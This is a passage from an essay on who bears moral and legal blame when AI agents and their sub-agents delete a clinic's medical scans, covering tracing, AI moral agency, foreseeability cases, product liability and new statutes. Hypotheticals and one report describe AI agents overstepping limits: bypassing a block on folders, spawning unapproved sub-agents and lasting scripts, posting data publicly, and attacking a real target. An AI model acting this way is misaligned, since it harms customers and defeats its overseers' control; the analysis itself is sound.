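Manuel Vargas has raised a more serious problem. His example is Jeff, who decides as a teenager to become more like the boorish boys who are popular with girls. He succeeds, and years later, as a manager, he lays off some employees in a thoughtless and hurtful way. By then he is too insensitive to notice anything wrong. We want to blame him, but at fifteen he could not have foreseen that he would lay people off. Timpe replies that tracing is much less troublesome than Vargas claims if we look more closely at what the knowledge condition requires. John Martin Fischer and Neal Tognazzini suggest that Jeff only had to foresee the outcome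 in broad terms, and a teenager can see that becoming a jerk will lead him to treat people badly.

The same reply helps with AI systems, as it did with Matthias's unpredictable lift, because foreseeing the kind of accident is enough. But blame can be traced to an earlier choice only if that choice was blameworthy. If the company tested the agent, limited its permissions and kept a backup that failed for an unrelated reason, there may be no earlier fault to trace the blame to.

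### Whether the parent agent can deserve blame

The parent agent was itself a maker when it wrote the vague instruction. A human manager who wrote the same message might well deserve blame, but people dispute whether the agent could. The dispute is about moral agency, the capacity to act for moral reasons and be responsible for what one does. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes this from moral status, which concerns whether something can be wronged. An infant, for example, has moral status but isn't responsible for anything.

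*Asymmetric Communication* (2026) divides the literature on AI moral agency into two camps. One holds that an AI system could in principle be a moral agent if its functional organisation were complex enough to support rationality, interaction and judgements about norms. The other denies that current systems are moral agents, because they lack consciousness, moral understanding or the ability to act *for* reasons rather than just in line with them.

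Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, takes the second side, arguing that responsibility requires an agent that owns its acts and stands behind them as commitments. In his view, a language model only maps inputs to probable outputs, and any meaning in those outputs comes from people. He adds that picking at random among probable words isn't choosing. He is right about randomness, which gives an agent no more control than the small chance of incapacity gives Kearns's Ernie. The point about mappings is weaker, because one could describe Ernie entirely in terms of atoms and he might still be responsible. The demand for commitments is harder to meet, because a parent agent that keeps no memory of a session after it ends can't regret a careless order the next day and do better, as a person can.

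The evidence from behaviour is mixed. In the replays of its attack, Mythos 5 responded to an explicit prohibition but not to evidence that its target was a real person, the kind of reason a morally competent agent should care about most. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* also concludes that current models lack robust moral competence, even when their output seems morally appropriate.

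A further difficulty is that a model gets its values from training that somebody else designed. Mele (2025), in *Moral Responsibility*, thinks that a kind woman whom manipulators turn overnight into a ruthless killer is not responsible for what she does the next morning. But the condition he draws from such cases applies to people whose manipulators erased values they already had and were responsible for, and a newly trained model had no such values to erase. Mele also imagines Athena, who springs into existence with a full set of beliefs and values. If she is possible, he sees no reason why she couldn't be responsible for her first act.

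Fischer's *Initial Design, Manipulation, and Moral Responsibility* (2021) favours the stricter view that responsibility requires the right kind of history. He and Mark Ravizza had earlier argued that people become responsible partly by coming to see themselves, on good evidence, as agents whose choices have effects and as fair targets for others' praise and anger. A language model can describe itself in these terms, but it may have learned to do so from human writing rather than from the results of its own actions. This condition would be especially hard to meet for a sub-agent that started a minute ago with one task and no memory of any other.

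Lawyers may not need to resolve any of this. In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) propose that courts treat an AI system's conduct as intentional when a particular legal rule requires intent, and attribute that conduct to the people or firms behind the system. Courts could do this without deciding whether the system has a mind. The clinic also loses little morally if the question stays open, because the people who deserve blame would still deserve it even if the parent agent did too.

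### The trained model

Variant (d) is the hardest case. Diana knew everything Ernie would do, whereas the parent agent chose the examples and the training method without knowing what the small model would do with a scan, and the harm came months later.

The small model itself is easy to rule out as a responsible party, because it only sorts files into those to keep and those to delete and has no concept of a clinic or a patient. The closest analogue in Mele's work is a "minuteling", a cloned body that receives a copy of a real person's psychology, lives for a minute and makes one moral decision. Mele is undecided about whether a minuteling is responsible. But a minuteling has everything the original person understood, whereas the small model copied only a pattern in the engineers' decisions. It could not ask someone about a folder of strange files, as an engineer could have.

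The engineers whose decisions the model copied did not know they were shaping it, and their decisions were sensible. The parent agent made the risky choice when it put a model that had not been trained on any medical images in sole charge of deletions. If a human contractor had done that, we could stop tracing responsibility at the contractor, who should have known that such models are unreliable on material unlike their training examples. But the parent agent was an AI, and whether it could deserve blame is doubtful, so we have to look further back for a person's choice.

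How much the people involved are to blame depends on what they knew. Suppose the agent reported that it had trained a model to take over the clean-up, and the engineer approved this without asking what the model did with unfamiliar files. That was negligent because it risked this kind of loss. If the agent never mentioned the model, the relevant choice is the earlier decision to let an agent with delete rights set up processes that would outlast it. The engineer, a manager or the developer could have foreseen that something the agent left behind might one day delete the wrong files, and the developer could have trained the agent to ask first. But the vaguer the danger, the weaker the case for blame, because nearly every decision to use software carries some risk of that sort. The model's months of good decisions weaken the case for blame by giving people a reason to trust it, but they also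 gave people plenty of time to check it, which strengthens the case.

So each person may deserve a little blame, and nobody very much. Zimmerman's argument that two people can each be fully to blame for one death also implies that shares of blame need not add up to a fixed total. A serious loss can therefore result from a few minor faults, without there being a culprit we have overlooked.

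## Foreseeable risk as the limit of responsibility

A minor fault can lead to an enormous loss, and the law has to decide how much of that loss the person at fault should pay for. The intervening-act rule limits liability according to what other people chose to do afterwards. Another approach limits it to the risks that made the conduct careless. If it was careless for a storage company to let an agent delete files unsupervised because it might delete something a customer needed, the company is liable when that happens. But suppose an engineer hears about the loss at two in the morning, drives to the office too fast and hits a cyclist. The deletion passes the but-for test for the cyclist's injury too, but the company is not liable for it under this approach, because danger to cyclists was not what made the unsupervised deletion careless.

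The Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of American law by the American Law Institute, takes this approach. Section 29 limits liability to harms that result from "the risks that made the actor's conduct tortious", meaning wrongful in civil law. H2O's *Proximate Cause (Scope of Responsibility)*, part of an open casebook for law students, explains that the Restatement calls this limit "scope of liability" because "proximate cause" is misleading, since the issue is not really whether the defendant caused the harm, and the person who has to pay is often not the nearest cause.

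*The Foreseeability of Human–Artificial Intelligence Interactions* (Kowert, 2017) quotes Section 34, which applies the same test where "a force of nature or an independent act" also contributed to the harm. Because the test is the same whether the other cause was a storm or a person, it is easier to apply to AI than the intervening-act rule. A court does not have to decide whether the sub-agent made a free and informed choice, only whether a deletion like this was one of the dangers that made the company's conduct careless. The UK taskforce's exception for acts of an unforeseeable kind also makes responsibility depend on foreseeability.

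### Unexpected victims, harms and actors

In *Palsgraf v Long Island Railroad Co* (1928), two railway guards helped a man onto a moving train and knocked a package from his arms. It was small, wrapped in newspaper, and not recognisable as fireworks. The fireworks exploded, and the shock knocked down some scales many feet away, which injured Helen Palsgraf. New York's highest court rejected her claim. Chief Judge Benjamin Cardozo wrote that "the risk reasonably to be perceived defines the duty to be obeyed". He reasoned that any carelessness with the package was not a wrong to Palsgraf, because nobody could have foreseen that dropping it would endanger someone so far away.

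Judge William Andrews dissented, arguing that everyone owes a duty of care to the world at large, so a careless person can be liable to anyone he injures. The law has to stop tracing consequences somewhere, but Andrews called this "practical politics" rather than logic. Zipursky (2009) partly sides with Cardozo, suggesting that the scope-of-risk rule makes most sense if negligence is a wrong to particular people.

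The clinic in the published script variant has never heard of the storage company, but unlike the railroad in *Palsgraf*, it could have foreseen the risk. Anyone who publishes a deletion program for general use can see that it might endanger the files of whoever runs it.

The leading English authority on unexpected harm is *Overseas Tankship v Morts Dock* (1961), usually called *The Wagon Mound* after the ship. The ship's crew spilled furnace oil into a Sydney bay. Some of it fouled the slipways of a nearby dock, and the oil later caught fire and burned the dock. The trial judge found that the ship's operators could not reasonably have known that this oil would burn on water. Under an older English case, *Polemis* (1921), they would still have been liable for the fire because it was a direct result of their carelessness. The Privy Council, then the final court of appeal for Australia, rejected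 *Polemis* and held that people are liable in negligence only for damage of a kind that a reasonable person would have foreseen.

Viscount Simonds gave a good argument for the change. Suppose one careless act causes the same unforeseeable fire damage to two neighbours, but only one of them also suffers a little foreseeable damage. Under *Polemis*, that neighbour could recover for the fire damage and the other could not, although the foreseeable damage was unrelated to it. Simonds added that the new rule could widen liability, since a person who could reasonably have foreseen the events that led from his act to the damage should not escape liability because the damage was indirect.

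*Home Office v Dorset Yacht Co Ltd* (1970) concerned harm caused by people for whom the defendant denied responsibility. In September 1962, three officers took a group of young offenders to an island in Poole Harbour and went to bed, leaving them unsupervised. Seven of them escaped on a yacht and crashed it into another. The House of Lords held that, if the alleged facts were true, the officers had owed the second yacht's owners a duty of care.

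Lord Reid thought that where a human act forms part of the causal chain, it must have been "very likely to happen", not just a foreseeable possibility. Someone who buys a lottery ticket can foresee winning, for example, but winning is not probable. If the act was likely, it doesn't matter whether it was innocent or criminal. Reid relied on a Scottish case from 1889, in which a promoter advertised that a balloon would come down at a recreation ground. It landed in a neighbouring field, and the crowd rushed in and ruined the crops. The court held that the promoter could be liable, although he had not wanted the crowd in the field, because their entry was only to be expected. Publishing a free script is similar because it invites strangers to run it, and some of them will skip the instructions.

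Reid's test is harder to apply to a sub-agent. If sub-agents with vague clean-up instructions delete something important in one job in fifty, the deletion is foreseeable but not very likely. The company would therefore be liable if the deletion counted as a mechanical failure but not if it counted as a human act. Section 34 avoids the problem by using one test for both.

### How to describe the harm

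Any accident looks improbable when described in enough detail. In the trained model variant, the loss of the scans depends on five conditions: the agent decides to train a model, it leaves medical images out of the examples, it hands over the clean-up without a review, the model classes the scans as clutter, and there is no backup. If each condition has a 30% chance, given the ones before it, the whole sequence has a chance of 0.3⁵, or about 0.24%. The company could plausibly say that nobody would have predicted it.

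But there are many other ways for an agent to lose a customer's files. If there are 400 independent ways, each with the same 0.24% chance, the chance that none of them happens is 0.9976^400, or about 38%, so the chance that at least one happens is about 62%. The company should have expected files to be lost, even though it could not have predicted how.

Many real paths share a step, so they are not independent. If all 400 began with the agent handing the clean-up to a model, a step with a 30% chance of happening, and were otherwise independent, the chance of at least one loss would fall to about 29%. That is still more than a hundred times the chance of the exact path.

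Each side in a lawsuit will choose the description of events that suits it. In *Palsgraf*, Andrews argued that once the fireworks exploded, injury "in some form was most probable". But he took the explosion as given, and nobody had expected it. Cardozo started from the harmless-looking package, and from there the injury was hard to foresee.

The outcome of *Jolley v Sutton London Borough Council* (2000) also depended on how the courts described the risk. A council left an abandoned boat beside a block of flats for over two years. The boat looked sound but was rotten. According to the Law Gazette's *Tort*, two boys aged 13 and 14 propped it up with a car jack to repair it, and it fell on the older boy and injured his spine. As e-lawresources' *Jolley v Sutton [2000] 1 WLR 1082* explains, the Court of Appeal thought it foreseeable that younger children would play on the boat and fall through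 the wood, but not that teenagers would try to repair it. The House of Lords described the risk more broadly, as children meddling with the boat and hurting themselves, and found the council liable.

The scope-of-risk rule offers some guidance, because it suggests describing a harm as one would when explaining why the precaution was needed. A council should remove a rotten boat because children will find ways to get hurt on it, and nobody would list those ways before giving this reason. Similarly, a company should limit what an agent can delete because the agent may delete files somebody still needs. "A blank access date makes a script delete X-rays" is too narrow to explain the precaution, while "an AI system causes harm" is too broad, because it would fit almost any mishap with an agent.

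This does not settle every case. Suppose again that the sub-agent posts the scans on a public website. That is a different kind of harm from the one the company risked by giving it delete rights, but it is an obvious danger of letting it open customers' folders. Whether the clinic wins may depend on which of these careless acts its lawyers rely on.

### Weighing the cost of a precaution

Whether conduct was careless often depends on how burdensome it would have been to take precautions. Judge Learned Hand expressed this as a formula in *United States v Carroll Towing* (1947). As Kowert sets it out, failing to take a precaution is negligent if B < PL, where B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of the harm and L is the size of the loss. If the precaution would only reduce the risk, P is the reduction in probability.

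Suppose the storage company could require a person to approve every new sub-agent, which would cost $2,000 a year in staff time. Without this rule, the company has a 1 in 500 chance each year of a $5 million loss, so the expected loss is $10,000 a year. With the rule, the chance falls to 1 in 2,000 and the expected loss to $2,500. The rule reduces the expected loss by $7,500 a year and costs $2,000, so under Hand's test the company is negligent if it doesn't adopt it.

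The rule is worth its cost only if approval prevents more than a fifth of the expected loss. An engineer who approves sub-agents as readily as users approve permission prompts may prevent very little of it.

The formula also helps a court decide how broadly to describe a harm. Suppose the risk that the approval rule removes is spread evenly over 400 paths. Blocking one path would save less than $19 a year, and no sensible company would spend $2,000 on that. The rule is worthwhile only because it blocks all of them. So a court that adds up the paths to decide that the company was careless should also treat a loss by any one of them as part of the risk, however unlikely that path was.

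Failing to take an inexpensive precaution can be negligent even when the harm it would prevent is unlikely. In *Jolley v Sutton London Borough Council*, the House of Lords held the council liable for an injury that was foreseeable but not particularly likely. The Lords noted that preventing the injury would have cost the council nothing extra, since it should have removed the abandoned boat anyway.

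Perry (2024) criticises the usual form of Hand's test for ignoring what a precaution costs other people. In one example, slowing a bus down would cost $50 by the usual measure and spare pedestrians $500 in expected injuries. But the passengers are medical practitioners on their way to a hospital, and arriving late would deprive patients of $480 worth of care. The full cost is $530, so the bus should not slow down, even though the usual test would make the driver liable for not slowing down. Likewise, if waiting for approvals cost the storage company's other customers more than $5,500 a year, the approval rule would do more harm than good.

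### Unpredictability as a design choice

In *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, Abungu (2026) argues that developers are responsible for the unpredictability of their AI agents because it results from their own "abstraction choices", or decisions about what to leave out of a design. An engineer who designs a coffee machine specifies that water and beans go in and coffee comes out, and ignores where the beans come from. Developers of AI agents likewise set a goal and let training find the means. They could use simpler, interpretable models such as decision trees, but they prefer large neural networks because these perform better. In Abungu's view, it would be unfair to let developers escape liability by saying that nobody could have foreseen what an agent would do, because they accepted that unpredictability in exchange for performance.

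Abungu answers the objection that the whole industry builds models this way by pointing out that courts have often found an industry's customary practice careless. A harder objection is that the simpler alternatives often can't do the job. A decision tree could not take a one-line instruction to cut a cloud bill and work out what to do, so the choice may be between an unpredictable agent and no agent. But even if no more transparent design was available, the developer could foresee the kind of accident that occurred, as the maker of Matthias's lift could.

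The Restatement, as Steenson (2023) explains, takes foreseeability out of the question of duty, which is whether the defendant owed any care at all, and considers it under breach, which is whether the defendant was careless. Most American states have not followed, according to Abungu. This matters because a judge decides the question of duty and can dismiss a claim before a jury hears it. Abungu therefore concentrates on this stage and proposes different reforms for different states:

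- Some states, such as Oregon, effectively presume that the harm was foreseeable. Abungu would leave their rule alone.
- Others, such as Iowa and Nebraska, presume a duty but let judges set it aside for reasons of policy. Abungu would allow this only in extraordinary cases, such as those involving national security.
- In states such as New York, judges examine the particular facts. Here, Abungu would have them treat as foreseeable any personal injury that results from an agent's misuse, malfunction or misalignment (behaviour that conflicts with what people intended).

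Abungu would not change the rules on breach or proximate cause, which juries usually decide on the facts.

In Abungu's example, an agent that schedules operations for a hospital wrongly moves a heart patient down the list, and the patient dies. The developer argues that the error came from an unusual interaction between the agent's planning and the hospital's data. In a state like New York, this argument might persuade a judge to dismiss the claim. Under the proposed rule, a jury would decide whether the developer had taken enough care. The proposal covers only personal injury, so it would not help the clinic recover for its lost scans, but it could help a patient whose cancer went untreated because the scans were lost.

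The developer could repeat the argument to the jury, since an unexpected chain of events can also defeat a claim at the proximate cause stage. Abungu thinks juries give both sides a fair chance there. Gabriel Weil, whose work Abungu builds on, would address the problem more directly by asking courts to take a broad view of foreseeability at that stage too.

### Letting the malfunction speak for itself

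Even if the harm was foreseeable, the victim has to show that the developer was careless, which is difficult when the developer holds the evidence. Ramakrishnan nevertheless defends negligence, with qualifications, as the main basis for liability when foundation models cause harm (*Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Foundation models are general-purpose models trained on very large amounts of data, and they underlie today's chatbots and agents.

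Many legal scholars prefer alternatives to negligence, such as strict liability. Ramakrishnan argues that negligence is general and flexible enough to cover models that can speak, act as tools and work as agents. Negligence is also more sensitive than strict liability to the benefits that a risky activity brings to outsiders. Perry's bus example suggests that courts do not always count those benefits properly, so this advantage depends partly on how they apply the negligence test.

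One of the two changes Ramakrishnan proposes is a malfunction doctrine like the one in product liability. If a model does something closely analogous to a crime or an intentional wrong, or clearly falls short of the safety people can legitimately expect, the victim could take the case to a jury without further evidence of carelessness. This would help the clinic if a sub-agent had bypassed a block on customers' folders and deleted them, because the clinic would not have to find the training mistake that caused this. The jury could still decide that the developer had been careful.

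The other change would widen the duty of care to cover economic and emotional injury when a model's behavior closely resembles serious human wrongdoing. This goes further than Abungu's proposal, which excludes purely economic loss. The change would probably not cover the buggy script, because misreading a blank date is a mistake rather than anything like serious wrongdoing.

Ramakrishnan also warns that the threat of liability can discourage developers from investigating and disclosing new risks. A foreseeability rule could make this worse. If a developer's tests show that its agent deletes unfamiliar files, the results are evidence that the developer knew of the danger. Courts can also ask what a developer *should* have known, but that is hard to establish when only the developer can find out. Ramakrishnan concludes that changes to liability rules cannot solve this, and that governments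 or independent experts need powers to make sure developers investigate risks in advance.

### The worry about unlimited liability

One concern is that if "injury from a malfunctioning agent" counts as a foreseeable kind of harm, the developer of a general-purpose agent could be liable for almost anything, which could discourage useful products. Abungu replies that a duty of care does not guarantee liability. Developers could still show that they had designed, tested and monitored the agent with reasonable care, or that the particular harm was not a foreseeable result of what they did. The duty would also be limited to personal injury, which would exclude many other claims.

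Abungu also discusses an objection from Dilan Esper and Gregory Keating, who argue that a duty to prevent unforeseeable injuries would be unreasonably burdensome and would not make anyone more careful, because people cannot guard against what they cannot anticipate. Abungu answers that foreseeability would still matter at the later stages, and that the duty might encourage general precautions such as more transparent models.

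These are good replies to the fear of liability for every *kind* of harm, but they do less to limit total liability. Suppose 10,000 people run the published script and one in a hundred loses important files. All 100 losses are of the kind that made it careless to publish the script untested. Hand's test partly answers this problem, because the total expected loss counts in deciding how much care is reasonable. When so many people are at risk, it is easy to justify making the script list the files it would delete and wait for confirmation. Whoever is responsible for the script may not have been negligent at all if they made sure it did this, but otherwise the scope-of-risk rule will not protect them from ruinous damages.

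A court that wants to cap total liability has to draw a more arbitrary line. Andrews described one in *Palsgraf*. If a railway's sparks set fire to a man's haystack and the fire spread to his house and his neighbour's, New York law let only the haystack's owner recover damages. Andrews defended the rule only by saying that courts had to stop somewhere.

### Where the two rules disagree

Sometimes the scope-of-risk rule ends liability where the intervening-act rule would not. Suppose the nightly script's burst of deletions exposes an unknown flaw in the cloud provider's hardware and starts a fire. Nobody makes a decision between the script and the fire, so there is no intervening act. But as in *The Wagon Mound*, nobody could have foreseen this kind of damage, and it seems right that the storage company should not pay for the building.

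The two rules also disagree when somebody does harm on purpose. In another version of the published script case, the agent accidentally leaves the storage company's login key in the script. A stranger who dislikes the clinic finds the key and uses it to delete the scans. Under Hart and Honoré's general rule, the stranger caused the loss and the company did not, because his act was free, deliberate and informed. Under section 34, the company can be liable too, because the danger of publishing a login key is that someone will use it.

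The scope-of-risk rule gives the better answer here, for the same reason that the decorator in *Stansbie v Troman* was liable for leaving the door unlocked. Kowert quotes a similar argument by the American judge Richard Posner that a zoo that lets a tiger escape cannot blame the tiger for mauling people.

American courts once held that a deliberate wrongdoer's intervention relieved an earlier negligent party of liability. In a 1910 case that Kowert describes, a railway negligently spilled petrol in a street and a man set it alight. The court held that the railway would escape liability if he had done so on purpose, but not if he had done so by accident while lighting a cigar. Kowert argues that courts have since moved towards treating such cases as ordinary questions of foreseeability, so an intervening act is unlikely to shield AI developers completely.

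Now suppose the script contains no key, and the stranger uses it to destroy records at the clinic where he works. Requiring a second person to confirm large deletions would have stopped him, and that check would have been easy to add. Sabotage by employees is foreseeable, so the scope-of-risk rule could make whoever is responsible for the script liable for leaving out the check. The intervening-act rule would not, and it is more persuasive here. The storage company never took responsibility for protecting this clinic from its own staff, and people who share useful tools should not have to guard against every deliberate misuse that an easy safeguard might prevent.

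Wright treats superseding causes and the playing-out of a risk as separate limits on liability. The two versions of the published script suggest a reason to keep both limits but make an exception to the first when the defendant had a duty to guard against the wrongdoer. The storage company had taken on the job of keeping the scans safe, so it should be held responsible for the leaked key, even though the stranger is far more to blame.

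## Who pays: principals, manufacturers and users

A negligence claim fails if nobody was careless. Under other rules, people must pay because of their role, whether or not they were at fault. For example, an employer pays for its employees' mistakes, and a manufacturer pays for injuries caused by its defective products. Someone can therefore have to pay even when nobody deserves much blame.

In practice, the clinic would start with its contract. The storage company promised to keep the scans, and in every variant except the published script, the clinic's own supplier lost them. Whittaker's *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* reports the UK taskforce's view that contracts will generally be the main way of allocating liability along an AI supply chain. Whether the storage company has to pay without being at fault depends on exactly what it promised. If it promised to keep the files, it broke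 that promise when they disappeared, however careful it had been, but the clinic has to show carelessness if the company promised only to take reasonable care. Cloud contracts also often cap damages at roughly what the customer has recently paid in fees, which may be far less than the scans were worth.

Neither the injured patient nor the second clinic, whose scans the published script deleted, has a contract with the storage company, so they need some rule other than contract to claim compensation.

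### Agents, subagents and instruments

Under vicarious liability, an employer must pay for wrongs that its employees commit in the course of their work, even if it chose and supervised them well. The rule is part of agency law, which governs people who act on behalf of someone else, called the principal, and under the principal's control.

Under section 3.15 of the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an agent may appoint a subagent only if the principal has authorised this or has led others to believe so. Suppose the storage company appoints an outside consultant as its agent to cut the bill and allows her to bring in an assistant, who deletes the scans. The assistant is a subagent, and the consultant is responsible to the company for what he does. He is also an agent of the company itself, so the company can be responsible to outsiders for his actions even if it never met him.

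The rule doesn't apply to AI systems, although it seems to fit the sub-agent variant. Under the Restatement's commentary, only persons can be agents or principals, and computer programs are "instrumentalities of the persons who use them", even when they malfunction in ways nobody expected. Mukherjee and Chang point out that a legal agent must consent to the relationship and owe its principal duties of loyalty, which software cannot do. English law reaches the same result because an AI system is not a person, and vicarious liability, as Mandagere explains, makes one person liable for another person's wrong.

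A company cannot use this gap to avoid responsibility for its software. Air Canada tried to when its chatbot misinformed a customer about fares, arguing that the chatbot was in effect a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) reports that the tribunal called this argument "remarkable" and rejected it.

Treating the sub-agent as an instrument can still leave victims worse off than if a person had done the work. If a human employee had carelessly deleted the scans, an injured patient who proved that carelessness could recover from the company even if its managers had done everything right. If an AI sub-agent makes the same mistake, the patient has to show that a person was careless or that a product was defective. Vicarious liability still helps if that person is an employee, so the company pays if the engineer was careless in giving the agent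 its task.

The company also loses the person it could have turned to for reimbursement. The human consultant would have to answer to the company for her assistant's mistake, but the parent agent has no money and owes no duties. The nearest substitute is the developer, but a developer usually sells access to software and does not promise to do the job, so the company's claim depends largely on the terms of that sale.

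Mukherjee and Chang describe an intermediate solution from Roman law. Enslaved people had no legal personality, but they could trade using a fund their master had given them to manage. The master was fully liable for deals he had ordered, but liable for other deals connected with the fund only up to its value. A modern version might tie liability for an AI agent to the budget its owner gives it. This could work for an agent that makes purchases, but not for the storage agent, which had little or no budget and could still destroy a clinic's records.

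### Duties that stay with the person who hands on the work

Some duties are non-delegable, meaning a person can hand over the work but remains responsible for whether it is done carefully. In *Woodland v Swimming Teachers Association* (2013), a ten-year-old girl suffered a serious brain injury during a school swimming lesson run by an outside contractor. The UK Supreme Court held that the education authority's duty to her was non-delegable, so the authority would be liable if the contractor's staff had been negligent, however carefully it had chosen the contractor.

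The taskforce added this subject to the final version of its statement. According to Mills & Reeve's *FutureProof* (2026), its example is an NHS trust that uses an AI diagnostic tool. The trust cannot escape liability for a defect in the tool by blaming the developer, but it can seek a contribution from the developer afterwards.

A patient harmed by the missing scan might therefore be able to sue the clinic, which could then claim against the storage company. The patient would not have to work out which of several unfamiliar companies had failed. But the duty in *Woodland* covers only work that is an integral part of what the defendant undertook to do for a vulnerable person in its care. Interpreting a scan clearly qualifies, but it is less certain that storing an old one does.

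The court in *Woodland* also required the contractor to have been negligent. The taskforce's example meets this condition because the developer was at fault. In the trained model variant, perhaps no person was careless and the only mistake was the model's. A court would then have to decide whether it is enough that the same mistake would be negligent if a human contractor made it. Deciding that it is enough comes close to imposing vicarious liability for machines, which English law rejects.

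### Whether the script is a product

American product liability is of limited use here because it applies only to businesses that sell or otherwise distribute products, and courts have traditionally treated software as information or a service. In *Winter v G. P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people became seriously ill after using a book about wild mushrooms to decide what was safe to eat. The court held that the ideas in a book are not a product, though it suggested in passing that software might be one if it fails to produce the result it was designed for.

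Courts have since become more receptive. In *Garcia v Character Technologies* (2025), a mother sued the maker of a chatbot after her fourteen-year-old son, who had become intensely attached to it, killed himself. The court refused to dismiss her product liability claim. It distinguished the chatbot's design, including its lack of age checks, from what the chatbot wrote. Mukherjee and Chang doubt that the decision will help much in cases about purely functional agents, which lack the humanlike features at issue in *Garcia*. They may be too pessimistic, because the storage agent's power to delete files without a trial run is also part of its design.

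The script itself fits product liability rules badly. It most resembles the result of a service, like a program that a contractor writes for one customer, and strict product liability does not normally cover services. Nobody sold the script to the storage company as a product, and it is not a component of the agent, since it runs separately after the agent has finished.

It is also unclear who made the script. If the agent is an instrument, the company made the script by using the agent, much as someone makes a document with a word processor. But the engineer chose none of the code and may never have seen it. The agent's developer had more influence over how the agent writes code, but knew nothing about this script or folder.

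A lawyer can avoid both problems by claiming that the *agent* is defective because it schedules deletion scripts without testing them. Similarly, if a factory machine cuts faulty brake parts, an injured driver can sue the machine's manufacturer for selling a defective machine, without showing that the manufacturer also made the brakes.

A crash in San Francisco shows what such a claim might look like. In October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise. Mukherjee and Chang recount that the taxi's software misclassified the collision as a side impact and pulled over, its standard response, dragging the woman about 20 feet. The taxi had no driver to blame, so they focus on the design, which applied a routine response where it was dangerous. The nightly script does something similar when it treats a blank date as a very old one.

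One bad script does not prove that the agent was defective, since careful human programmers also write bugs. For a design defect, most American courts ask whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk. Requiring the agent to list the files a script would delete before scheduling the script would be a good candidate. This test resembles negligence, although it concerns the product rather than the developer's conduct. Product liability generally excludes purely financial loss, and courts have not settled whether erased files count as damaged property. The patient's claim for physical injury would avoid that difficulty.

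In England, strict liability under the Consumer Protection Act 1987 is even less help. Whittaker reports that pure software is unlikely to count as "goods" under the Act, although the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, plans to review this. The Act can cover an AI system built into a robot, but probably not the same system running in the cloud.

### The European rules

Under the EU's new Product Liability Directive, software counts as a product even if it runs in the cloud, and the developer of an AI system counts as its manufacturer. The manufacturer is liable for a defect even if it was not careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires.

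As a business, the clinic cannot claim under the Directive. A patient could not claim for the lost files either, because the Directive covers the destruction of data only if the data were not used for professional purposes. But the patient could claim for injury to health, and could rely on the Directive's presumptions about defects and causation.

Several provisions matter for agents that make other things.

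- **Continued learning.** In deciding whether a product is defective, a court must consider the effect of its ability to keep learning or acquire new features. The preamble adds that a manufacturer that designs a product capable of developing unexpected behaviour should remain liable when that behaviour causes harm. Under this rule, the maker of Matthias's lift could not escape liability just because the lift had changed its own settings.
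- **Control after sale.** A manufacturer can normally defend itself by showing that the defect probably did not exist when it released the product. It cannot do so if the defect comes from software, an update or a missing safety update within its control. Being able to supply updates is enough for control, so a developer that hosts its agent and regularly updates it will seldom be able to use this defence.
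- **Acts of third parties.** The manufacturer's liability to the victim is not reduced because someone else's act or omission also contributed to the harm. Fault by the victim can reduce it.
- **Products for one's own use.** A manufacturer can be someone who develops a product only for their own use.

Under the last provision, the storage company might be the manufacturer of the nightly script, even though nobody sold it, because the script is software and the company put it into service. The company would then be strictly liable to an injured patient for a program that none of its staff wrote. This result is odd but defensible, since the company is the only party that can inspect the script and it benefits from the lower bill.

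The published script is more likely to fall outside the Directive, which does not cover free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. The preamble also excludes "the mere source code of software" because it is information. Many scripts run directly from their source code, with no separate finished program, so it is hard to separate the information from the product. A court could also treat the publication as commercial if the company did it to advertise its services.

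The small trained model stopped learning when the parent agent handed over the clean-up, and the parent's developer can't update it. The developer therefore probably lacks the control needed to count as the model's manufacturer. A patient could still argue that the parent agent was defective because it put an untested model in charge of deletions. The rule on unexpected behaviour supports that argument, but the developer could reply that customers expect a capable agent to build models, and that the customer should test what the agent builds.

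The Directive leaves claims in negligence and contract to national law. The European Commission proposed a separate directive to make negligence claims over AI easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025.

### California's bar on blaming the machine

California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars one defence in cases where an AI system allegedly caused harm. A defendant who developed, modified or used the system may not argue that it caused the harm autonomously. In the sub-agent variant, neither the developer nor the storage company could defend itself by saying that the sub-agent decided on its own to delete the scans.

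The claimant still has to prove negligence, a defective product or some other wrong, because the statute does not itself make anyone liable. Defendants keep their other defences and may present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the comparative fault of other people or entities. The developer could argue that an old clean-up rule would have deleted the scans anyway, that nobody could have foreseen such a deletion, or that the storage company was at fault for keeping no backup.

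The distinction between a barred defence and permitted evidence may be hard to maintain. A defendant cannot argue that the agent acted by itself, but can argue that it did something so unusual that nobody could have foreseen it, and a lawyer could support both arguments with the same logs. The second argument requires evidence about what the developer could have known, so showing that the agent acted autonomously is no longer enough.

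AB 316 also leaves open how a jury should divide liability between the developer and the company when it finds both at fault. The statute presumably prevents the jury from assigning part of the fault to the agent, since the agent isn't a person who could pay damages.

### CreatorBot and its scrapers

Mukherjee and Chang offer a method for that problem and apply it to their example of the market report. They call the agent that writes the report CreatorBot and the sub-agents that copy the copyrighted material ScraperBots.

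One argument is that each human involved has a defence under American copyright law. Direct infringement requires a deliberate act of copying, and the user only asked for a report. Contributory infringement requires knowledge of specific infringements, or wilful blindness to them, which a general request does not show. Vicarious infringement requires the right and ability to supervise the copying, and the user may not even know that the ScraperBots that do the copying exist. The developer can say that it sells a general-purpose tool with many lawful uses.

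Mukherjee and Chang propose examining the AI system for evidence of human fault, without treating it as a person. Each of their three tests stands in for something a court would normally look for in a defendant.

1. **Goal-directedness**, as evidence of intent. What did the developer train or instruct the system to pursue? A reward for gathering data as fast as possible, with legal compliance a low priority, suggests recklessness.
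2. **Predictive processing**, as evidence of foresight. Could the system predict the harm? If its logs warned of probable copyright infringement and it carried on, the developer can hardly say that the infringement was unforeseeable.
3. **Safety architecture**, as evidence of care. Did the developer build reasonable safeguards? A short list of banned websites is weak if a filter that recognises copyright notices was feasible. Letting CreatorBot start ScraperBots without telling the user also counts against the developer.

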